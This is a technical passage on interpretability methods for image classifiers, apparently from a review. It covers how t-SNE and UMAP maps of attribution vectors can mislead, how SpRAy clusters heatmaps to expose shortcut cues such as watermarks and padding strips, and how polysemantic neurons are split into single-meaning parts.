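Computing the attribution vectors takes little compute. Each image needs a forward pass only as far as the target feature and a backward pass only from there to the source layer. If the source layer is directly below the target, multiplying activations by weights replaces the backward pass. Hamblin and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GeForce RTX 2080 gaming graphics cards. Making an atlas for every feature in a layer takes more compute, because the features can share one forward pass per image but each needs its own backward pass. For mixed3b, that would mean 480 backward passes per image.

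Storing the vectors is also manageable, but storing all the distances between them is not, because a full table for n images holds about n² distances. The figures below assume 1,000 scores per image and four bytes per number.

| Images | Attribution vectors | All distances | 15 nearest neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 MB | 400 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 100,000 | 400 MB | 40 GB | 12 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 4 GB | 4 TB | 120 MB |

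The last column allows eight bytes per neighbour, four for its index and four for its distance. Since t-SNE and UMAP mainly use the nearest neighbours, modern versions find them approximately and never build the full table. de Bodt and colleagues report that t-SNE programs now handle tens of millions of points. Storing the vectors themselves becomes a problem only if one keeps a separate score for every position. With mixed3b as the source layer, each image would have 376,320 scores, and 10,000 images would take 15 GB.

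More images don't always improve the map. Carter and colleagues usually used a million activation vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough, and a complete atlas took them from several minutes to several hours to make. Larger samples are useful for catching rare cases. If a feature responds to something that appears in one image out of 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten examples. UMAP links each point to 15 neighbours by default, so each of the ten would have at most nine links to others in the group and at least six to other images. The ten might then not appear as a group. A larger sample or fewer neighbours would help, although using fewer neighbours can also create false groups.

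### How maps mislead

Even with well-chosen images and a suitable distance, the map itself can be wrong. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) give a simple demonstration in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*. They scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square and placed the square at an angle in three-dimensional space. PCA maps these points perfectly, but t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, broke the square into clumps with gaps between them. Two common measures of map quality barely reflected this, because most points still had roughly the right neighbours.

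Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map does not show how strongly the data are clustered. This is because adding the same number to every squared distance in a dataset multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula for p by the same factor, which cancels, so t-SNE draws the same map. For example, squared distances of 18, 21 and 38 from the yellow banana give the same probabilities as 118, 121 and 138, although the duck's bill is 45% further away than the green banana in the first case and only 8% further in the second.

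They also showed that nearly identical data can give very different maps. They took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on these data. Equal distances are an extreme case, but distances between high-dimensional vectors do tend to be similar.

A single added point can also erase real clusters from a map. In one experiment by Bergam and colleagues, t-SNE correctly separated 400 points in 2,000 dimensions into two groups. When they added one more point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the map. The new point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, although adding several could change the shape of its clusters.

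Attribution vectors could produce such a point. Two images that excite a feature equally strongly through entirely different units have vectors at right angles. If each vector has length 5, the two are 7.1 apart, but each is only 5 away from the all-zero vector of an image of a grey wall. Hamblin and colleagues remove images with small attribution vectors, which also removes the points most likely to cause this problem.

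Maps can also hide the fact that an image belongs between two groups. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, used t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping clouds and got two separate clusters. They then added one point and moved it in small steps from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Near the middle, a step of 1% of the distance made the point jump from one cluster to the other on the map. InceptionV1's dog-head units combine a pathway for left-facing heads with one for right-facing heads. An image of a dog looking at the camera might activate both pathways, but a map could place it in one group and suggest that the network never mixes the two.

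Unusual images can be hard to spot for the same reason. Liu and colleagues mapped an image classifier's activations for its usual test photographs and for pictures of textures, which it had not been trained to recognise. Some of the textures landed in the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme, however far it lies from the other points in the data. In a sample of financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users with the 5,000 ordinary ones, while PCA mostly kept them apart. This kind of map is therefore the wrong tool for finding a single image that activated a feature for an unusual reason.

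UMAP can also do the opposite and split continuous data. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP, and to a lesser degree t-SNE, broke up the continuous development of cells in the human forebrain. Results can also vary from run to run. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP maps of nerve fibres that have different artefacts despite identical settings. Even a smooth path across a map may be false. Carter and colleagues traced one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, but cautioned that they did not know what the path looks like in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists suggesting progressions that don't exist among the known faults of these methods.

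Researchers, mostly biologists who use such maps to sort cells into types, disagree about whether the maps are still worth drawing. Some critics have called them arbitrary. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) replies that the critics judged the maps by how well they preserve distances, which they aren't meant to preserve, and that the maps preserve neighbours and known cell types well enough to be useful. Both sides accept that the distances are unreliable. For attributions, this means that two images next to each other on an atlas probably have similar vectors, and looking at the photographs can confirm it. Gap widths, island sizes and the distances between islands are poor evidence of anything.

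### Checking a map against the original vectors

The most useful check is to look for groups in the attribution vectors themselves and use the map only to display them. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering method on two-dimensional coordinates because the resulting clusters will reflect the map's distortions.

Applying UMAP before clustering can make the groups harder to interpret. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes clustering the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. After UMAP, clustering produced 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it produced 139 groups that were easier to interpret, for example by how noisy the signal was, but it left more of the data unassigned.

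Clustering in the original space has drawbacks too. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering methods in place of the grid and found the resulting icons less interpretable. That judgement was subjective, however, and is weak evidence of which groups are real. De Bodt and colleagues mention a compromise of reducing the data to five or ten dimensions before clustering. They call the results promising but say the approach needs more validation.

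Anders and colleagues use spectral clustering, which first gives each image new coordinates based on its neighbours. They use these coordinates both to assign the clusters and to draw the map. The map is easy to read because its islands match the cluster labels, but this match is not evidence that the clusters are real, since the map and the clustering are not independent.

To measure how distinct two groups are, one can return to the original distances. The silhouette score of an image compares a, its average distance to its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

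s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 when they touch. If the two bananas form one group and the duck's bill another, the yellow banana's score is (6.16 − 4.24)/6.16, or 0.31. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged but lowers the score to 0.08.

Another simple test is to repeat the map with different random starts and numbers of neighbours. A group that appears across these maps deserves more confidence than one that appears once. Liu and colleagues found that a low perplexity is especially likely to create small false clusters. They developed a score for how unstable each point's position is, and recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly. Calculating this score for 5,000 images took 16 seconds on a laptop. A second score, which finds points that would jump between islands,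 took about half a second per image even with shortcuts, so checking 10,000 images would take well over an hour. This second score identified the misplaced textures moderately well, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The Gap Index, which Ros and colleagues propose, tests the empty areas directly. It connects neighbouring points on the map into triangles and compares each triangle's share of the total area, A, with the share Â that the same three points have in the original space:

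D = (A − Â) / max(A, Â)

A triangle that covers 4% of the map but only 1% of the original area has a D of 0.75, which means the map has stretched it. The overall index averages the absolute values of D, giving more weight to large triangles. When Ros and colleagues opened gaps in a map of 5,000 points as a test, the index rose from 0.44 to 0.75, while the other measures barely changed. Computing the index for 250,000 points took about ten seconds on a laptop, where the other measures ran out of memory at that size. The index may be less informative for long attribution vectors. In a space with many dimensions, the original triangles can all have similar areas, and the index then mostly reflects how densely the points lie on the map.

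Another check is to draw a map from data that contain no groups. Shuffling each channel's scores among the images keeps the channel's typical score size but breaks up the combinations of scores across channels. If the shuffled vectors produce islands as distinct as the real ones, the real islands are not evidence of separate reasons. Hamblin and colleagues report none of these checks for their atlases, so the regions in them are best treated as suggestions about where to look.

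## Grouping heatmaps to find a classifier's strategies

Researchers have also looked for groups in the attribution vectors themselves, mostly to check how image classifiers reach their answers. Here the target feature is the classifier's score for a category such as "horse", and the source layer is usually the pixels, so each attribution vector is a heatmap. A cluster of explanations is a set of images whose heatmaps for the same category are more similar to each other than to other heatmaps. If a person can say what a cluster's heatmaps have in common, researchers call the cluster one of the classifier's strategies.

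Images in such a cluster don't have to look alike. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's name in the corner of the picture. A racehorse and a pony in a stable would have similar heatmaps if both pictures carried the name, but two nearly identical photographs of a horse would have very different heatmaps if only one did. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) clustered both the frames and the heatmaps from a recording of a neural network playing the video game Breakout. The frames formed many small groups, mostly of moments close together in time. The heatmaps formed two or three larger groups that matched phases of play, such as before and after the network dug a tunnel through the wall of bricks.

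### From heatmaps to a graph

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), developed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, first computes a heatmap for every image of a category with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size by adding up the scores within each square of a grid. The main experiments used a 20 by 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per image, but grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

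Next, SpRAy links each heatmap to the k heatmaps closest to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for 400 images. The links form a graph, which a matrix W records:

wᵢⱼ = 1 if i is among the k nearest neighbours of j, or j is among those of i; otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0

The number of links that image i has is its degree, dᵢ. If D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the *graph Laplacian* is

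L = D − W

The method estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of L. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector **x**, called an eigenvector, satisfies L**x** = λ**x**. To see the connection with groups, give each image i a number xᵢ. Then

**x**ᵀL**x** = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. This sum is zero only if linked images always have the same number. If the graph is in one piece, every image must therefore have the same number. If it is in two separate pieces, we can choose one number for each piece. Each independent choice adds an eigenvalue of zero, so the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups.

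For example, take six heatmaps in two groups of three, with every heatmap linked to the other two in its group:

| Graph | Eigenvalues, from the smallest |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same groups joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| All six heatmaps linked to one another | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

The first graph has two eigenvalues of zero. In the second, the extra link raises the second eigenvalue to 0.44, but the large jump to 3 still comes after the second eigenvalue. This jump is the *eigengap*, and its position suggests how many groups there are. In the third graph, the jump comes after the first eigenvalue because there is only one group.

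The eigenvectors show which images belong together. For the second graph, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44 is roughly (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so the signs of its entries separate the two groups. With real data, one takes the first few eigenvectors, uses each image's entries in them as its coordinates, and applies an ordinary clustering method.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which adjusts for the degrees, so that they could compare categories with different numbers of images. To show how the eigengap disappears when groups overlap, they also drew random points around four centres spaced 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, the gap clearly indicated four groups. At 0.8 there was no clear gap, although the points still came from four centres.

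### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers, using the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One classifier was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns in eight fixed regions of the picture and computes a weighted sum of the summaries. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

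The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" heatmaps had gaps after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies:

- recognising a horse and its rider
- recognising hurdles and other surroundings of riding events
- recognising a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- recognising a source tag in landscape-format pictures.

The source tag, a small copyright notice from a website of horse pictures, appears on about a fifth of the horse images. For both the neural network's heatmaps and the photographs, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

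A cluster of heatmaps suggests that the classifier relies on the tag, but changing the pictures is a more direct test. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test images, it also recognised a much larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it, while the neural network's share hardly differed. Classifiers that get the right answer from cues like this tag are often called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.

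The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can find a known fault, which is easier than finding a new one.

Heatmaps can reveal different strategies in classifiers whose error rates suggest the same one. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses when a picture contained hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Many of these pictures show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this view probably made the horses easier for the network to recognise.

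The eigenvalues can also show which categories to inspect first. If the second eigenvalue is close to zero, the heatmaps nearly fall into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue of the 20 categories and "boat" the next lowest. The "boat" heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on water. Because boats in front of the water hid it, they often received negative scores, which means they lowered the classifier's score for "boat".

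### An unexpected cue for aeroplanes

The neural network result is more impressive because it was new. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had several unusually large gaps. In one small cluster, the heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers hadn't noticed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

The edges were partly artificial. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded non-square photographs by repeating their border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips above and below the photograph. The photographs of aeroplanes against a blue sky also formed their own cluster, but only the heatmaps showed that the network was using the strips.

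To test this, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways, all of which lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures. Random noise in the added area lowered it most, and plain sky blue least. These drops are weak evidence by themselves, since noise makes a picture look unnatural and cropping removes part of it. But the researchers also tested pictures without aeroplanes, and there sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score. Strips at the top and bottom raised it more than strips at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned this association from pictures of the sky.

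For most aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps were concentrated on the aeroplane itself, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not mainly depend on the padding strips. SpRAy found a cue that contributed to the score, but the other measurements were needed to determine how much it contributed.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 categories but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore replaced this step with a score that ranks the categories automatically. They divide a category's heatmaps into clusters in several ways, for example into 2, 3 or more groups, and measure how well separated the clusters are each time. The measure, from Fisher discriminant analysis, is high when the cluster averages are far apart and the images within each cluster are close together. The category's score is the mean over all the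 clusterings:

τ = (1/m) Σ R(C)

where m is the number of clusterings and R(C) is the separation of clustering C.

A high τ pointed to several suspicious cues in VGG16. The images in one "garbage truck" cluster all had the same watermark. In a cluster for "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. "Carton" images had two different watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.

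To check the ranking, the researchers looked for such cues by hand in 103 categories. Among the 20 with the highest scores, a higher τ was a good sign that a category contained a suspicious cue. Among the 20 with the lowest scores and 63 chosen at random, the ranking was close to chance at predicting these cues, and even some of the lowest-scoring categories contained them. The researchers decided which cues counted as suspicious, so the check is partly subjective.

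They also tested the method on handwritten digits, where they could control the cue. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained a separate network on images in which 20% of the examples of that digit had a distinctive colour and all other examples were white. They then coloured all the test images to see whether the network mistook other digits for the one that had been coloured in training. The heatmaps split clearly into coloured and white examples for six of the ten digits. There was no split for 8, although the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. The heatmaps for 1 split clearly, but the network made comparatively few such mistakes. SpRAy can therefore miss a cue that affects the output, and a clear split does not show how much the cue matters.

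Anders and colleagues tried to find such cues from the network's activations, without computing attributions. Their method looks for outliers among the hidden activations of a category's images. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained a network on the modified collection. The method was hardly better than chance at finding the images with the patch. But when they put the patch on 10% of all the images and labelled every one of these "airplane", it found them perfectly. In the first experiment, every patch appears next to a real aeroplane, so the patch is less useful for classification and the image stands out less than in the second, where the patch is the only sign that a picture of a frog should count as an aeroplane. They did not run SpRAy on the same data, so the experiment shows a weakness of this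 activation method but not that attributions would do better.

### Position in pixels, content in channels

A pixel heatmap records where the evidence is, so clustering pixel heatmaps mostly separates strategies by position. Attributions to a hidden layer can separate them by content, because different channels respond to different things. Suppose one picture has a source tag on the left, another has the same tag on the right, and a third has a horse's head on the left:

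| Picture | Pixel scores (left, right) | Channel scores (tag, horse) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on the left | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Tag on the right | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Horse's head on the left | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

Grouping by pixel scores puts the first picture with the third, because their evidence is in the same place, while grouping by channel scores puts it with the second, because their evidence is of the same kind. The channel scores are summed over space to remove the position information that a hidden convolutional layer also records.

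The Fisher vector classifier probably had two source-tag clusters because shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same square distorts them differently, so the same tag ends up with a different shape and position. A person has to notice that both clusters involve the same cue.

Anders and colleagues computed τ at several depths of VGG16. They expected deeper layers to represent the same content more consistently when its appearance varies. But for "laptop" and "mountain bike", τ was highest at the pixels. The most distinct laptop cluster showed computer-drawn laptop lids, all from the same angle on a white background, and the images in the most distinct mountain-bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark. These cues are in nearly the same place in every picture, so pixel heatmaps suit them well.

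For "swimming trunks", τ was highest at an intermediate layer. One cluster there consisted of pictures of men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of them. This was only the third most distinct cluster, and the first two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. A distinct cluster can therefore reflect a good strategy, and someone has to look at the pictures to tell whether it does. Three categories are also too few to show which layer is best in general.

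### Brain scans without the skull

Researchers have since also clustered heatmaps in medical imaging. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. They used 990 scans from each group. Researchers often remove the skull from the scans before training, and Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this step creates an artificial cue at the edge of the brain.

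They applied spectral clustering to the heatmaps to compare what the networks relied on and to study the scans they misclassified. Their clearest evidence came from retraining the same kind of network on altered scans. Average accuracy was 71% with the skull and 82% without it. They then reduced the scans to black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the outlines. Without the skull, accuracy was still between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness threshold. Networks trained on scans without skulls had heatmaps concentrated at the edge of the brain.

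The networks therefore need little more than shapes and outlines. This is less clearly a fault than relying on a source tag, which has nothing to do with horses, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis. The outline may be a legitimate sign of the disease that leads the networks to neglect other signs. Clustering heatmaps can't settle whether relying on the outline is a fault, because that depends on medical knowledge. The researchers also used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions, so their heatmaps could not show evidence against a diagnosis.

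### A test with known groups

In the examples so far, researchers mostly judged the clusters by whether they made sense. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, instead used datasets in which they knew which images contained a misleading cue, and checked whether SpRAy could find them. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each of five tasks:

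| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Whether the person is labelled male |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour tint, which differs between two hospitals |
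| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of the first four datasets, each with 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class had one value of the cue, such as a dark background, and 98% of those in the other class had the opposite value, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and only the other had ten exceptions. They left Follicles as it was, with 125 exceptions in one class and 114 in the other.

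Most of the networks relied heavily on the cue. Accuracy was 51%, hardly better than guessing, on new images from symmetric Squares, where all combinations are equally common.

SpRAy should then separate the exceptions from the rest of their class. The counts below follow from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender report:

| Dataset and class | Exceptions found | Other images wrongly grouped with them |
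|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 6 of 10 | 24 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 8 of 10 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Follicles, not growing | 70 of 125 | 22 |
| Follicles, growing | 92 of 114 | 53 |

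Only five of the nine datasets gave usable groups for both classes, and the groups were consistently accurate only on Squares. There were no usable groups for either version of Blond, for asymmetric Smiling, or for healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17.

#### Complex cues and small groups

The method did worse as the cue became more complex. Background brightness changes the whole picture in the same simple way. Whether someone looks male depends on many smaller things, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps may have no single pattern in common. The watermark result is more surprising, since SpRAy's best-known success involved a copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, whereas every picture in Smiling had a watermark somewhere between invisible and solid, so any division into two groups is partly arbitrary.

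A group as small as ten images may be too varied to show a common pattern, and other cues can line up with a class by chance. In Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar, and all of these happened to show healthy tissue, so SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the tint. In Blond, it often grouped them by background colour.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions among the cancer images. Among the healthy images, which came about equally from both hospitals, it labelled only 67% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The subtlety of the tint may matter more here than the number of images.

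Some of these failures may be failures only by the study's own standard. If the background colour happened to predict blond hair, the network may have used it, and SpRAy would have been right to group the images that way. Delzer and Bender could not check this because they had no labels for these accidental cues. The networks trained on Blond also relied less on the intended cue than most of the others did, so there was less to find. Neither explanation accounts for the failure on asymmetric Smiling. That network correctly classified only 1% of new images of the kind that had been rare in training, so it clearly relied on the watermark, but SpRAy still gave no usable groups.

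#### How much a person had to do

Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering methods on the coordinates from the eigenvectors, but these almost never gave usable groups. They instead drew t-SNE and UMAP maps of the coordinates and marked the clusters by hand. Any judgement based on such maps can be wrong. UMAP, for example, often split the large group into several pieces, which could be mistaken for separate strategies.

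They suggest that the automatic methods struggled with the difference in group sizes. This can happen with k-means, one of the four, because it minimises the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre. Suppose 490 images lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and ten exceptions lie at 2. Separating the exceptions gives a total of about 41. Cutting the large group in half and leaving the exceptions with the nearer half gives about 25, so k-means would split the large group instead of separating the exceptions, despite the wide gap between them.

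The choice of layer had the largest effect on the results. For Squares, a layer in the middle of the network worked better than one near the end, while the more complex datasets usually needed one of the last layers. On the CelebA faces, heatmaps that made sense to a person often gave poor clusters, and on Squares, less clear heatmaps often gave good ones. Consistency within a group and differences between groups seem to matter more than how clear the heatmaps look.

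Delzer and Bender could recognise a good setting because they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue would have found the same groups. The only widely usable alternative they know of is labelling the images by hand.

The errors matter because many methods for correcting a classifier require labels showing which images contain the cue. RR-ClArC, one such method, retrains the network to make its output less sensitive to the cue. On Follicles, it raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. Wrong labels may not explain all of this difference, because on symmetric Squares, where SpRAy's groups were almost perfect, the same method scored 86.8% with SpRAy's groups and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such differences mainly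 to the small validation sets they used to choose the best version of the corrected network. In most of the datasets, these sets contained only two images of each rare kind.

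## Splitting a neuron that responds for several reasons

Researchers use the same kind of clustering to split a neuron with several meanings into parts with one meaning each. They cluster the images that activate the neuron, assuming that each meaning activates it through different upstream units. If so, images that share a meaning should have similar attribution vectors and form their own cluster.

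Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. Suppose it had only four upstream units, which respond to glowing digits, florets, bright patches and faces, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2. (The units and weights are invented.)

| Picture | Upstream activations (digits, florets, bright patches, faces) | Attribution vector | Sum |
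|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (6, 0, 1, 0) | 7 |
| Cauliflower | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 6, 1, 0) | 7 |

The channel has an activation of 7 for both the picture of a clock and the picture of a cauliflower, but the cosine similarity of their attribution vectors is only 0.03. The attribution vectors of other clock and cauliflower pictures should be close to one of these two.

### Unrelated meanings, facets and shared shapes

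Dreyer and colleagues found several neurons in ResNet-50 that fit this pattern. One responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. In both cases, clustering the attribution vectors separated the two kinds of image.

Results are less definite for faceted neurons, because the clusters depend on how finely the images are divided. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in Inception V3 that responds to underwater scenes. They got one cluster of general scenes, such as coral, and another of scuba divers when they strictly limited how much the images in a cluster could differ, but the two merged when they loosened the limit. They clustered activations instead of attributions, but clustering attributions involves the same choice.

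Images that look different can also activate a neuron for the same reason. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. If the same upstream units detect the triangles in both, the attribution vectors should be similar, and it would be a mistake to split the neuron into a windmill part and a dog part. Dreyer and colleagues found that attributions did not divide the images this way. Similarly, O'Mahony and colleagues got a single cluster for a neuron that responds to many kinds of elliptical objects.

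The assumption can fail in two ways. If an upstream unit already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, both kinds of picture can reach the neuron through that unit, and their attribution vectors will look alike. Separating them would require attributions from an earlier layer, where the two are still distinct. A single meaning can also reach the neuron by several routes and split into several clusters. InceptionV1's dog-head units, for example, combine separate pathways for heads facing left and right, so their images might form two clusters although "dog head" is one meaning. Because a cluster shows only a route to the neuron, a person still has to judge whether it is a separate meaning.

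### PURE and its virtual neurons

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Find the 100 ImageNet test images that activate the neuron most, using its strongest response anywhere in each image.
2. Compute each image's attribution vector at the layer directly below, with gradient × activation.
3. Divide the vectors into k clusters with k-means.
4. Treat the centre of each cluster as a "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, compute its attribution vector and find the nearest centre.

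K-means starts with k centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns k clusters, so with k set to 2, it splits even a neuron that has only one meaning. Two clusters also can't fully separate three meanings, which seems to be what went wrong with neuron 1177 in ResNet-50.

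The virtual neurons are labels for groups of images and do not change the network. A researcher can therefore say which virtual neuron an image belongs to, but cannot switch that virtual neuron off or directly create a synthetic image for it.

#### Why activations are a worse guide

O'Mahony and colleagues also start from the 100 images that most activate a neuron, but they describe each image by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, averaged over all positions. They cluster the images by these activations and use each cluster's average as a direction in activation space. For one neuron that responded to both apples and sports, they found a separate direction for each.

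The directions made sense to people in a small test, where all eight participants correctly identified the image that did not belong with the others. But the test only shows that the images within a group look alike, which doesn't mean they activated the neuron for the same reason.

Comparing activations can also separate images that a neuron responds to for the same reason. For example, two photographs might both activate the neuron for vegetation on the horizon, but one also contains an aeroplane. If the aeroplane makes another neuron in the same layer return 12 instead of 0, the two lists of activations are at least 12 apart. The attribution vectors for the vegetation neuron can still be almost identical, because upstream units that respond to the aeroplane get scores near zero if they have little effect on the vegetation neuron.

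Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on every neuron in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each top image to the region relevant to the neuron and passed the crops through CLIP, which represents each image as a vector. They measured the average distance between crops in the same cluster and between crops in different clusters. On all three networks, with two to five clusters, attributions gave better-separated groups than activations. On ResNet-101 with two clusters, grouping by attributions did almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, another image model, which the researchers treated as an ideal visual separation.

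A similar method works in a language model. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) multiplied the inputs of each neuron in GPT2-small by the neuron's weights and clustered the results. The typical distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when Foote clustered the inputs without the weights. This is weaker evidence than the CLIP comparison, because Foote measured each set of distances with the same vectors that produced the clusters.

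#### Where PURE fails

Both approaches can fail when most of a neuron's top images come from one ImageNet category, such as "lacewing" (a kind of insect) for neuron 614 or "buckeye" (the nut of a horse chestnut tree) for neuron 1055. Images from the same category have very similar attribution vectors, so k-means with two clusters tends to put the dominant category in one cluster and everything else in the other. It tends to do this even if some of the other images activated the neuron for the same reason as the dominant category, or for several different reasons.

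CLIP can also be a poor way to evaluate groupings. It separates the dogs from the windmills because they are different kinds of object, so the correct grouping for the triangle neuron would count as a failure. The same problem arises with neuron 1032, which seems to respond to lines radiating from a point. CLIP is most useful for evaluating neurons that respond to recognisable objects, and it may underrate attributions for neurons that respond to abstract shapes.

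Rare meanings are also easy to miss. Foote found a neuron in GPT2-small with one meaning that was almost 50 times as common as the other. Among the 100 top images that PURE uses, a meaning this rare would appear about twice. O'Mahony and colleagues discard clusters of fewer than five images, which removed three images of net-like patterns for the neuron that responds to apples and sports. Foote partly avoids the problem by including examples that reach at least 75% of the highest activation, without choosing the strongest of these.

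### Rewiring a channel without changing the output

Hesse and colleagues split a channel by changing the network itself. They use ImageNet's category labels to find suitable channels. A channel is a candidate if, for two or more categories, it accounts for more than 3% of the attribution for the category's score in at least 75% of that category's training images.

Many candidates respond to something the categories share, such as the fur of two dog breeds. To exclude these, the researchers average the channel's attribution vectors over the images of each category. They call the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5. The similarity was 0.47 for "digital clock" and "cauliflower". They chose the threshold by hand, after checking that almost all category pairs below it had unrelated names.

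They then replace the channel with three new ones. The first drops only the connections that matter mainly for the second category, and the second drops only those that matter mainly for the first category. Both keep the connections that do not clearly belong to either category, so these count twice. The third, residual channel contains only these shared connections, and the network subtracts its output from the sum of the other two.

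In the invented example, the original weights were (3, 2, 1, −2). The clock channel gets (3, 0, 1, −2), the cauliflower channel gets (0, 2, 1, −2), and the residual gets (0, 0, 1, −2). Adding the clock and cauliflower weights and subtracting the residual restores the original weights, so nothing changes for the layers above.

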